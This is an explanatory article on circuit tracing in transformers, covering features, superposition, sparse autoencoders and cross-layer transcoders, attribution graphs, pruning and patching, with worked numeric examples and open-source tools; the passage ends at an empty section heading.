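# Circuit tracing in transformers and the assumption that features are stable

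## What are features and circuits in a transformer?

Circuit tracing is a method for explaining why a language model produced a particular output. The models it is used on are transformers, the type of neural network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside neural networks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. To trace a circuit, a researcher breaks the model's internal activity on a prompt into units called features, names each feature in ordinary language, and calculates how strongly the features acted on one another and on the output.

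The result is a diagram whose boxes are labeled with words. Readers rely on these labels and assume that a feature is the same thing, with the same meaning, wherever it appears, for example in another text or in a second extraction of features from the same model. To understand this assumption, one needs to know how a transformer computes and where its features come from.

### One token's path through the model

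A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of about 50,000 entries. At each position, it scores every entry in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. For example, most English speakers would continue "keep that in" with "mind", and we can follow the last token, "in", through the transformer.

The model first replaces "in" with its embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that it learned for that token during training. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. It may have a few hundred entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer contains an attention module and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and each of the two adds its result to the stream h:

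h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Neither step overwrites anything. After any number of layers the stream is still the original embedding plus the sum of everything the layers have added, so a researcher can ask how much each part contributed. "Reading" here means multiplying the stream by a matrix that picks out certain directions in it, and "writing" means addition. Information stays in the stream unless a later part adds its negative. (The equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step. For a fixed input it comes close to a linear operation, and most of it folds into the neighbouring matrices.)

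Only attention moves information from one position to another. An attention module consists of several heads that work in parallel. At the position of "in", a head computes a query vector q = W_Q h. It also computes a key k = W_K h and a value v = W_V h at that position and every earlier one, using the stream at each position. The dot product of the query with a key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension, gives a score for the key's position. A softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one, called the head's attention pattern. The head then averages the value vectors using these weights, multiplies the average by a fourth matrix, W_O, and adds the product to the stream at "in".

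The query and key matrices form the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The value and output matrices form the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from there and what effect the copy has. In the example, a head's QK circuit might give "keep" a high weight, and its OV circuit might then add a vector that raises the score of "mind".

Elhage and colleagues found heads of this sort in a model with a single attention layer and no MLPs. They also found that these heads make a kind of mistake that reveals how they work. Suppose one head supports both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its OV circuit receives only the source token, "keep", and not the current token, "in" or "at". So the head must also raise the scores of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

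The separation also lets researchers run the model once, record all the attention patterns, and run it again with those patterns held fixed. In an attention-only model, the output scores are then a linear function of the input tokens, which makes them far easier to break down. Circuit tracing adopts this method of freezing attention.

The MLP works on each position by itself. It multiplies the stream by a matrix W₁, which commonly expands it to about four times its length, applies a nonlinear function σ to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length:

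MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The original transformer used ReLU for σ, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The entries of the expanded vector are the neurons. MLPs hold roughly two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and researchers often credit them with transforming information and retrieving facts, while attention moves information between tokens.

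After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream at "in" into a score, or logit, for each possible next token, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Since the stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum, up to normalisation. Part of the logit for "mind" comes from the heads and MLPs. Another part comes directly from the embedding of "in", which passes down the stream and reflects only which tokens tend to follow "in", regardless of context. The same direct path helps a model predict "Obama" after "Barack".

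### From neurons to directions

Some neurons come close to representing a single concept. A neuron for blue, for example, would be strongly active at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and raising or lowering its activation by hand would push the output towards or away from blue things. Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several concepts with no apparent connection. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to images of cats and images of cars.

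In the residual stream there is not even a reason to expect meaningful entries. One could rotate the whole coordinate system of the stream, rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, and the model would behave exactly as before. The individual axes therefore have no special standing. (The MLP's neurons differ in this respect, because σ acts on each of them separately.)

Researchers have responded by looking for directions in the space of activations, whether or not those directions line up with any axis. The idea behind this is the linear representation hypothesis. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, state it roughly as follows. A concept corresponds to a direction φ; adding φ to the activations pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept, and the projection φᵀh measures how strongly the concept is present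 in h. On the strong version of the hypothesis, every activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of such directions,

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where the weights α depend on the input and the directions φ do not. The weak version claims this only for some concepts. Barez and colleagues cite counterexamples to the strong version and treat the hypothesis as an approximation that works in some settings.

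A feature is a direction or learned unit in a model's activations that researchers take to represent one property of the input or of the upcoming output. The literature has no single definition. Barez and colleagues tie a feature to a concept that humans can interpret, and require that its activation predict the concept and have a causal effect on the model's behaviour. Bereska and Gavves define features as the units that do not break down into simpler independent factors, even if people have no word for them. The choice of definition matters to the later question of whether features are the right units of explanation.

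### Superposition

In a space with d dimensions, at most d directions can be perpendicular to one another, but a language model presumably has use for many more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent more features than they have dimensions by giving them almost perpendicular directions. The number of such directions grows exponentially with d, so a stream with a few thousand dimensions has room for an enormous number. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, the features interfere with one another, and when one is active, the readings of others shift slightly.

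Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this trade in very small networks. Such a network receives a list x of feature values, compresses it to fewer dimensions, and tries to rebuild the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions. For example, three features in two dimensions can have directions of length one, spaced 120 degrees apart: φ₁ = (1, 0), φ₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and φ₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so any two of these directions have a dot product of −0.5.

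If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the stored vector h is (1, 0). Reading it along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The last two numbers are interference, since features 2 and 3 are absent and their values should be zero. Both are negative, so ReLU (with b set to zero) changes them to 0, and all three feature values are recovered exactly from a two-dimensional vector.

This works because only one feature was active:

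| Active features | Stored vector | Readings of features 1, 2, 3 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features are active, the network still identifies the right pair, but at half strength. When all three are active, the vectors cancel and the network recovers none of them. The arrangement is therefore worthwhile only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, the average squared error is about 0.004. A network that gave features 1 and 2 an axis each and ignored feature 3 would have an error of 0.05, about thirteen times as much. The advantage disappears once each feature is active a little under half the time.

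The same example also produces polysemantic neurons. If each axis is a neuron, feature 1 moves the horizontal neuron by 1, and features 2 and 3 each move it by −0.5. Features 2 and 3 move the vertical neuron in opposite directions. Both neurons therefore respond to more than one feature, even though each feature has a definite direction. Polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove superposition. Barez and colleagues cite work in which they arose even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own.

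### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Unlike in the toy network, researchers don't know the feature directions in a real model and have to find them from the activation vectors alone. They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds an activation vector from a few active features. They train it on activations collected from one place in the model as it processes a large body of text.

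An SAE has two halves. The encoder multiplies the activation vector h by a matrix, adds a bias and applies ReLU or a similar threshold, which yields a much longer vector z of feature activations:

z = ReLU(W_in h + b_in)

The length of z is usually a fixed multiple of the length of h, commonly between 2 and 16. Most entries of z should be zero for any given token. The decoder then rebuilds the original as ĥ = W_out z. Each column of W_out is the direction of one feature, and the corresponding entry of z is the amount of that feature present. The full set of features that one training run learns is called a dictionary.

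Training minimises a loss with two terms, averaged over the activations:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second, the sum of the entries of z multiplied by a constant λ, penalises the use of many features at once. Counting the active features would be a more direct penalty, but the count has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot minimise it. Designers commonly fix the decoder's columns at length one, because otherwise the SAE could shrink every activation and lengthen the columns to compensate, which would lower the penalty without making anything sparser. Other variants drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations for each token, with k commonly between 32 and 150.

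The three arrows from the previous example show why sparsity helps. Suppose the SAE receives the vector (−0.5, 0.87), which is feature 2 on its own. A dictionary of arrows along the axes needs two active units to rebuild it, with activations summing to about 1.37. A dictionary that contains φ₂ needs one unit with activation 1. Both rebuild the vector perfectly, but the second has the lower sparsity penalty.

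An SAE gives each feature a direction and activation values, but not a label. To label a feature, a person or an automated pipeline collects the passages on which the feature is most active and writes a short description of what they have in common.

A transcoder is built much like an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding the vector it was given. The reconstruction term in its loss therefore compares ĥ with the MLP's actual output. An SAE feature describes what is in the stream at some point, whereas a transcoder feature describes part of what the MLP does. The feature's encoder direction specifies what it responds to in the input, and its decoder direction specifies what it adds to the output. Because these sparse features replace the MLP's nonlinear neurons, researchers can directly calculate how much one feature contributes to a later one. *Circuit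 Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the paper from the AI company Anthropic that introduced the current form of the method, uses transcoders rather than SAEs for this reason. Its transcoders are cross-layer, which means that their features also write to the MLP outputs of later layers.

### The induction circuit

A circuit is a set of connected components or features that researchers claim work together to carry out some behaviour. One can draw any run of a model as a graph, with components or features as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a part of that graph. Some researchers look for one circuit behind a whole task, using many example prompts. Others, including those who do circuit tracing, look for the circuit behind a single output on a single prompt.

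The standard example of a circuit uses attention heads as its nodes. In the sequence A B C A B, where each letter stands for an arbitrary token, the natural continuation is C, since C followed B earlier. Elhage and colleagues (2021) found that small transformers with two attention layers make this prediction using two kinds of head, one in each layer.

The first layer contains a previous-token head. At every position, this head attends mainly to the position just before and writes information about that token into the current position's residual stream. At the third position, the stream already holds "this token is C" from the embedding, and the head adds the equivalent of "the previous token was B".

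The second layer contains the induction head. At the fifth position, the current B, the head forms a query from the token's identity. It forms its keys from what the previous-token head wrote. The query for B matches positions whose preceding token was B, and the third position is the only one. The QK circuit therefore directs the head's attention to C, and the OV circuit copies that token's identity and raises the logit for C at the output. If there is no match, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and has almost no effect.

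A one-layer model cannot run this procedure because the induction head's keys depend on the output of a head in an earlier layer. Elhage and colleagues call this dependence K-composition. They tested the account on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow which could not help, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. The account also requires the second-layer QK circuit to match a token with itself and the OV circuit to copy a token to itself. They examined the matrices and found that, by their chosen measure, all the induction heads in the model did both.

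### Patching, and two ways for a part to matter

Watching where a head attends does not establish what the model would do without it. To find out, researchers intervene. Patching means replacing or changing an internal activation and measuring what happens downstream. The replacement usually comes from a second run on an altered prompt, though some experiments use zero or an average value. In symbols, if M is a measure of performance, such as the margin by which the correct token's logit beats that of a rival, the effect of a part S on a prompt is

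effect of S = M(normal run) − M(run with S replaced)

For the induction circuit, the altered prompt could be A D C A B. Here C follows D, so the previous-token head writes "preceded by D" at the third position. The model then runs on the original prompt, A B C A B, with that head's output replaced by its output from the altered run. The induction head's query for B no longer has a match, so the margin for C should fall. If it fell from 6 to 1, to use invented numbers, the effect would be 5, or five sixths of the model's original performance. A finer version, path patching, changes only what travels along one edge. For example, it could change what the induction head receives from the previous-token head, while every other component that reads the third position still receives the original output.

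An experiment of this kind tests whether a part is necessary: take it away, and see how much of the behaviour goes. The converse experiment tests whether a part is sufficient. It keeps S as it was, replaces everything outside S with activations from the altered run, and checks how much of the behaviour survives. Barez and colleagues express both as fractions of normal performance:

necessity = 1 − M(S replaced) / M(normal run)

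sufficiency = M(everything except S replaced) / M(normal run)

In the invented example, the previous-token head has a necessity of 5/6, or about 0.83. Its sufficiency would be close to zero, because its output doesn't affect the model's prediction unless an induction head uses it. The two heads together might have both high necessity and high sufficiency.

A part can also be sufficient without being necessary. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, one previous-token head feeds several induction heads. Suppose that any one of those induction heads, together with the previous-token head, could make C the top prediction. A researcher who removed the induction heads one at a time would still see the model predict C each time, and might conclude that none of them mattered.

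## How does circuit tracing follow information through the layers?

For one prompt and one predicted token, circuit tracing calculates how much each active feature added to each later feature and to the output. Researchers can then work back from the prediction to the words of the prompt without first choosing which part of the model to test, as patching requires. They can use patching afterwards to check the path they traced.

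Ameisen and colleagues applied the method to two Anthropic models, a small research model with 18 layers and the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained one cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for each model. For each prompt, they then built a simplified copy of the model, calculated the contributions, pruned the resulting graph, and labeled what remained.

### The cross-layer transcoder

A CLT has a separate set of features for every layer of the model. Let h_ℓ be the residual stream at layer ℓ and m_ℓ the output of that layer's MLP. The features of layer ℓ read the stream through an encoder matrix:

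z_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_in^ℓ h_ℓ)

JumpReLU compares each entry with a threshold. An entry above the threshold passes through unchanged, and any other entry becomes zero. Each feature has one decoder vector for its own layer and another for every later layer. The CLT's estimate of an MLP output therefore adds up contributions from that layer and all the layers before it:

m̂_ℓ = W_out^(1→ℓ) z_1 + W_out^(2→ℓ) z_2 + … + W_out^(ℓ→ℓ) z_ℓ

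Training minimises the sum of two losses:

L_reconstruction = Σ_ℓ ‖m̂_ℓ − m_ℓ‖²

L_sparsity = λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖w_i^ℓ‖ · z_i^ℓ)

Here w_i^ℓ is all the decoder vectors of feature i in layer ℓ joined end to end, and λ and c are constants that the researchers choose. The tanh function levels off at 1. If c‖w‖ equals 1, activations of 1, 2 and 4 give penalties of 0.76, 0.96 and almost 1.00, whereas the L1 penalty from the previous section would give 1, 2 and 4. The tanh penalty therefore comes closer to counting the active features, because it is only slightly larger for a strongly active feature than for a moderately active one. The factor ‖w‖ prevents the CLT from lowering the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate, which SAE designers prevent by fixing the length of the decoder columns. If the CLT halves an activation and doubles the decoder vectors,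 the penalty stays the same.

The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active per token.

Ameisen and colleagues let features write to later layers because models often write the same information at several layers. In many models the length of the residual stream vector grows exponentially from layer to layer, so information from an early layer fades in relative terms unless later layers write it again. A per-layer transcoder, whose features write only to the MLP output of their own layer, needs a new feature for each repetition. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path consisting entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) replaced that path with features in layer 1. This makes the graph easier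 to read, but if the model builds up its answer over several layers, the CLT hides that process.

### The replacement model and its local version

The replacement model is the original model with the CLT substituted for all the MLPs. Attention works as before, but each layer adds the reconstruction m̂_ℓ to the stream instead of m_ℓ. The reconstructions are imperfect, and errors accumulate because an error in one layer changes the input to the next layer's features. Even with the largest CLT, the replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts.

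To get closer to the original, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, the outputs of its MLPs and its normalisation denominators (the numbers by which layer normalisation divides the stream). The local model reuses the recorded patterns and denominators instead of computing its own. At every layer and token position it also adds an error term, which is the part of the MLP's output that the CLT missed:

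r_ℓ = m_ℓ − m̂_ℓ

With this correction, the first layer's MLP output is exactly right. The next attention layer receives the correct stream and combines it with the recorded weights, so its output is right too. The same holds for every later layer through to the logits, so all the local model's activations match the original's.

The match holds only for the recorded prompt, because a different prompt would need different error terms, attention patterns and denominators. The match is also guaranteed by construction, so it is not evidence that the CLT computes its answer the way the model does. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it further away.

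### Why the contributions add up exactly

Freezing the attention patterns and normalisation denominators makes every connection between features linear. Suppose a feature at an early position doubles in strength. In the original model, this could change the queries and keys of later heads, and therefore where they attend. The feature's effect on a later position might then more than double, or shrink. With fixed attention weights, each head is a linear operation, as in the attention-only models described earlier. Normalisation becomes division by a fixed number, and the residual stream only adds, so the early feature's effect exactly doubles.

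The one nonlinearity left is the threshold of each feature. For this reason the calculation concerns a feature's pre-activation, the number its encoder produces before JumpReLU compares it with the threshold. For a target feature t, this number is the sum of the contributions A(s→t) from all its sources s:

pre-activation of t = Σ_s A(s→t)

(If the transcoder has bias terms, they add a constant.)

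These contributions are the edges of the attribution graph. The graph has four types of node:

- an embedding node for each token of the prompt;
- a feature node for each feature that is active at a given position;
- an error node for each error term;
- an output node for each likely next token.

Embedding and error nodes have no incoming edges, because the computation begins at the embeddings and an error term is by definition the part that the CLT can't explain.

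If s is a feature, the edge to t is its activation multiplied by a virtual weight:

A(s→t) = z_s · w(s→t)

w(s→t) = Σ_ℓ dec(s, ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ→t) enc(t)

The sum runs over the layers that s writes to before t reads the stream. For each such layer ℓ, dec(s, ℓ) is the vector that s adds per unit of activation, and enc(t) is the direction that t's encoder detects. The matrix J between them is a Jacobian, which describes how a small change to the stream at the source's position and layer ℓ would change the stream at the target's position and layer.

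Software computes Jacobians by working backwards from the target and differentiating each operation it passes through. A stop-gradient makes the software treat a quantity as a constant during this process. Ameisen and colleagues place stop-gradients on the attention patterns, the normalisation denominators and the MLP outputs. They include the MLP outputs because the graph's features already represent what the MLPs do. If the Jacobian also passed through the MLPs, the edge from s to t would include effects that travel through other features, and the graph would count them twice.

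J is then a sum over all the direct paths from source to target. At each layer, a path either stays in the residual stream at the same position, which leaves the vector unchanged, or moves to another position through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by the head's attention weight and OV matrix. Suppose the source is at "Digital", the target is at the end of the prompt, and two attention layers lie between them. The information can move to the end in the first layer and stay there, stay at "Digital" in the first layer and move to the end in the second, or move to a word in between and then to the end. J adds up these routes for every head.

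An edge for a per-layer transcoder is simpler, because the source feature writes to only one layer. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a model that takes images as well as text. It uses this simpler edge, which combines one decoder vector, one frozen Jacobian and one encoder vector.

A single backward pass from node t gives its edges from all earlier nodes, as *circuit-tracer* describes for an open-source version of the method (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025). Building the whole graph thus takes about one backward pass per active feature and output. The alternative, switching off each feature in turn and rerunning the model, takes one forward pass per feature just to measure the effects on the output.

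The basic approach is older than the CLT. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) traced paths through per-layer transcoders one step at a time, each time keeping only the paths with the largest contributions. Ameisen and colleagues instead judge a node's importance by all the paths that run through it.

### A small example

Imagine a residual stream with only two dimensions. The target feature sits at the last token of the prompt. Its encoder vector is (1, −0.5) and its threshold is 1. It has three sources:

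- Feature one is active at an earlier token, with activation 2 and decoder vector (1, 0). An attention head carries its output to the last token with an attention weight of 0.8. The head's OV matrix is the identity, so it copies the vector without changing its direction.
- Feature two is active at the last token itself, with activation 1 and decoder vector (0.5, 0.4).
- The error term at the last token is (0.2, −0.1).

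Each edge is the dot product of the arriving vector with the target's encoder vector:

| Source | Vector that arrives at the target | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| Feature one | 2 × 0.8 × (1, 0) = (1.6, 0) | 1.6 |
| Feature two | 1 × (0.5, 0.4) = (0.5, 0.4) | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 |
| Error term | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25 |
| Sum | (2.3, 0.3) | 2.15 |

The sum exceeds the threshold, so the target is active with a value of 2.15. Feature one accounts for about three quarters of this. About an eighth comes from the error term, which the graph does not explain.

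A researcher can also use the edges to predict what would happen if a source changed. Changing feature one from 2 to −2 makes its edge −1.6, so the sum falls to −1.05 and the target switches off. Reversing the sign of feature two lowers the sum only to 1.55, so the target stays on.

Suppose that on a slightly different prompt the head gives feature one's token an attention weight of 0.3. The edge from feature one shrinks to 0.6 and the sum to 1.15, just above the threshold. A researcher comparing the two graphs would see a weaker edge between the same two features, with the same activation at its source. The graphs wouldn't show why, because the difference comes from the head's queries and keys, and both graphs treat the resulting attention weights as given.

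*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the trade-off similarly, saying that the direct effects are exact but leave out any influence a feature has on attention patterns. For the induction circuit described earlier, a graph can therefore show that the head copies C to the output, but not how matching B with B directs the head to C.

### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Most contribute very little to the prediction, and Ameisen and colleagues remove them in two rounds.

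They first replace each edge with its absolute value and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix P. It holds the share of each node's input that comes directly from each other node. Multiplying P by itself gives the shares that arrive through one intermediate node, P³ gives those that arrive through two, and so on. The total influence over paths of every length is

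B = P + P² + P³ + … = (I − P)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Each node's score is its influence on the output nodes, weighted by the probability of each output token.

In the small example, the three edges of 1.6, 0.3 and 0.25 become shares of 0.74, 0.14 and 0.12. If the target feature supplied half of the input to the only output node, and its sources affected that node only through the target, their scores would be 0.37, 0.07 and 0.06. Because the calculation uses absolute values, a source that strongly suppressed the target would score as highly as one that strongly activated it.

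The first round of pruning ranks the nodes by score and keeps the highest until they account for 80% of the total influence. The second does the same for the remaining edges, with a cutoff of 98%. These settings typically remove about 90% of the nodes and 20% of the behaviour the graph explains, and they reduce the number of edges by a factor of about 500.

Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of cutoffs arbitrary. They took the graph for a prompt in which the model has to abbreviate "International Advanced Security Group" and pruned it at four settings. Completeness here is the share of the important nodes' input that the remaining graph accounts for, counting removed nodes as errors.

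| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Training a sparser transcoder also produces a smaller graph. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, replicated the method on open models. They compared sparser training with pruning on GPT-2 and got the best results by combining the two. They recommend training a transcoder with roughly five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should contain, then pruning the excess.

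### Labels and supernodes

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, each initially just a numbered unit with an activation. To label a node, a researcher looks at the passages on which the feature is most active, the output tokens it directly promotes or suppresses, and its neighbours in the graph.

Features in early layers tend to be the easiest to label, since many respond to one word or a few closely related ones. Features in the middle layers are more abstract and take more work. Late layers contain many features that promote a particular output, which Ameisen and colleagues call "say X" features. The team sometimes started with automated labels but generally found human labels more reliable.

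Human labels can be wrong as well. In a study of addition, researchers first labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5". They later tested it on every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, a complete check that few subjects allow, and found that it responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The two descriptions are easy to confuse in ordinary text because a sum ending in 5 tends to follow wherever the feature is active.

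Graphs also tend to contain several features that play nearly the same role. The researcher merges these into a supernode, which appears as a single box in the diagram. For example, one prompt that called for an acronym activated three features for the word "digital", each for different spellings or contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for this task, and all three features had positive edges to the same later features. An edge between two supernodes is an average over their members, with more weight on target features that get most of their input from outside their own group.

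The right grouping of features depends on the prompt and on what the researcher wants to explain. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features by their decoder vectors or their connections, but no automatic method covered all the groupings they needed. Others have since tried to automate the grouping. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses extra test prompts to decide which features to group and what to call them. *ADAG* (2026) clusters features by their attribution profiles and generates a description of each cluster.

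### How a model completes an acronym

Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model continued with "DAG". The organisation is invented, so the model had to assemble the acronym from the words in the prompt.

In the simplified graph, three main paths lead to the output, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". At each word, a supernode of features responds to that word. Attention heads carry this information to the end of the prompt, where it activates features that promote the word's first letter in the right place in the acronym. For example, "Digital" activates "say D_" and "Analytics" activates "say _A", where the underscore stands for any letter. Further on, a supernode labelled "say DA_" combines the first two letters, and "say DAG" promotes the complete answer.

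Each word also has a direct edge to the output, representing information that passes through attention heads without activating any further feature. Two other groups of features, one that responds to being inside an acronym and another that responds to an N at the start of one, also have positive edges to "DAG". This makes sense because the model has to detect that an acronym is due and that its first letter is already there.

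The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect it matters mainly by affecting where the attention heads attend. Their method can't confirm this, for the same reason it couldn't explain the drop in attention from 0.8 to 0.3 in the small example.

### Testing a graph with constrained patching

The graph describes the local replacement model, so its explanation of the acronym is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, a researcher changes a feature's activation and injects the result into the original model.

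Cross-layer features complicate this step. For example, a feature may write to layers 2 and 3. In the original model, what happens in layer 2 may cause part of what happens in layer 3. If the researcher adds the feature's vectors to both layers while the model runs, layer 3 receives the change directly and then again through its response to layer 2. Over many layers, this double counting could become large.

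Constrained patching avoids this problem. Before the run, the researcher chooses a range of layers and calculates what every MLP output in that range should be after the change. During the run, those outputs stay at the calculated values whatever happens in earlier layers. Only the layers after the range recompute their MLP outputs in response to the change. Attention patterns keep their original values throughout, as they do in the graph.

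For the acronym, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of every feature in one supernode at a time. Suppressing the features for a word also suppressed the features for its initial, and "say DA_" weakened when they suppressed either "Digital" or "Analytics". Both results fit the graph. Suppressing "say _A" at the same strength barely changed the output, possibly because this supernode contains one feature while "say D_" contains six. Multiplying the feature by −5 did have an effect.

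These results are more informative about indirect effects than about direct edges. With attention frozen, a direct edge is nearly certain to pass the test, because the patch repeats the linear calculation that produced the edge. In the small example, reversing feature one has to lower the target's pre-activation by 3.2. Suppose that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes a word. If a researcher suppresses A, B is almost certain to drop, so the test is whether C also drops and the word becomes less likely.

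The choice of layers to patch also affects the measured effect. The "Analytics" features act on the output mostly through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG", which are in layer 13 and later. If the patched range covers all of those layers, the "say" features can't respond, so the measured effect is smaller. For each supernode, Ameisen and colleagues chose the range that had the largest effect on the output. This choice can bias the tests towards confirming the graph, so a successful test is better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size.

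An alternative, iterative patching, recalculates the features within the range so that they can affect one another. This captures more of the effects, but each round of encoding and decoding adds error.

### Connections that hold on every prompt

An attribution graph, which Lindsey and colleagues call an "execution trace", covers a single prompt. It can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how the model adds arbitrary numbers. To find which features interact in general, researchers can look for connections that do not depend on the prompt.

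A source feature can affect a later one directly through the residual stream, directly through attention heads, or indirectly through other features. The first of these routes is the same on every prompt, apart from the source's activation. Its strength is the dot product of the source's decoder vectors with the target's encoder vector:

V(s→t) = Σ_ℓ dec(s, ℓ)ᵀ enc(t)

This is the edge formula without the source's activation and with the Jacobian replaced by the identity matrix, because the information stays at the same token position. V is a global weight, and for feature two in the small example it is 0.3. For feature one it is 1, but this connection did not contribute on that prompt because feature one was active at a different token and reached the target only through attention.

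Global weights suffer from interference, the side effect of superposition that appeared in the three-feature network. With millions of features, nearly every decoder vector overlaps somewhat with nearly every later encoder vector. Many of these overlaps never matter because the two features are never active together, and the size of a weight is a poor guide to whether it matters. Ameisen and colleagues examined connections in the 18-layer model on about 150 million tokens of text. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together in that text. Some of these pairs may be active together in other text, so the researchers treat the result as suggestive of interference.

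One remedy is to multiply each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the features are active together:

adjusted weight = V(s→t) · E[z_t z_s] / E[z_t]

E is the average over a large body of text. If the source's activation is always 2 when the target is active, the fraction equals 2 and the weight doubles. If the two are never active together, the weight becomes zero. For a feature labelled "say a game name", this adjustment removed many connections to unrelated concepts.

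The adjustment also removes some connections that matter. If one feature reliably prevents another from becoming active, the two never appear together, so their adjusted weight is zero even though the connection has a real effect. Conversely, a tiny weight can become prominent just because two features often occur in the same places.

Another remedy is to study a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues took the 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the connections between these features made sense. Features for the individual numbers feed into "lookup table" features, which respond to combinations such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. These feed into features for properties of the sum, such as "ends in 5".

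The lookup step is there for a mathematical reason. If a feature's pre-activation is a sum of one part from each number, then

pre(1 + 4) + pre(2 + 3) = pre(1 + 3) + pre(2 + 4)

since both sides contain the same four parts. A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be above its threshold on both additions on the left. At least one addition on the right would then be above it too, although neither sums to 5. No single feature can therefore detect a sum directly from the two numbers, and an intermediate layer of features has to narrow down the combinations first.

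### Open tools

Anthropic's models are closed, so outside researchers can't trace circuits in them. In May 2025 the company released circuit-tracer, a library for tracing circuits in open models. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), participants in its fellowship programme wrote the library, and Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. The first demonstrations used the small models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

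The library needs only a prompt, a model and a set of trained transcoders. By default it traces the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer are enough to cover 95% of the probability. It uses the pruning algorithm of Ameisen and colleagues and offers constrained and iterative patching, using iterative by default. A model's transcoders are often much larger than the model, so Hanna and colleagues keep the decoders on disk and load them when needed. This let them trace models with up to 14 billion parameters.

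PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, in the public index of Python packages, lists the following transcoders for version 0.5.0:

| Model family | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B | 2B |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | 1B |
| Qwen 3 | 0.6B to 14B | none |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | none |
| GPT-OSS | none | 20B |

This package comes from a fork, a separately maintained copy of the code, so its version number and features may differ from the original project's. Support for Gemma 3 relies on a part of the software that the page describes as experimental and slower.

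Neuronpedia offers the same kind of tracing in a web browser, without programming. Users had made more than 7,000 graphs there by the time Lindsey and colleagues published their replication. In April 2026 the site added graphs that include attention. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes the new version, which builds on work by the research group OpenMOSS. It replaces attention layers with their own sparse units and lists the pairs of features that cause each unit to attend from one position to another. In the small example, these pairs would be used to explain why the attention weight was 0.8. So far the site offers these graphs for one model, Qwen3-1.7B.

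### The cost of training

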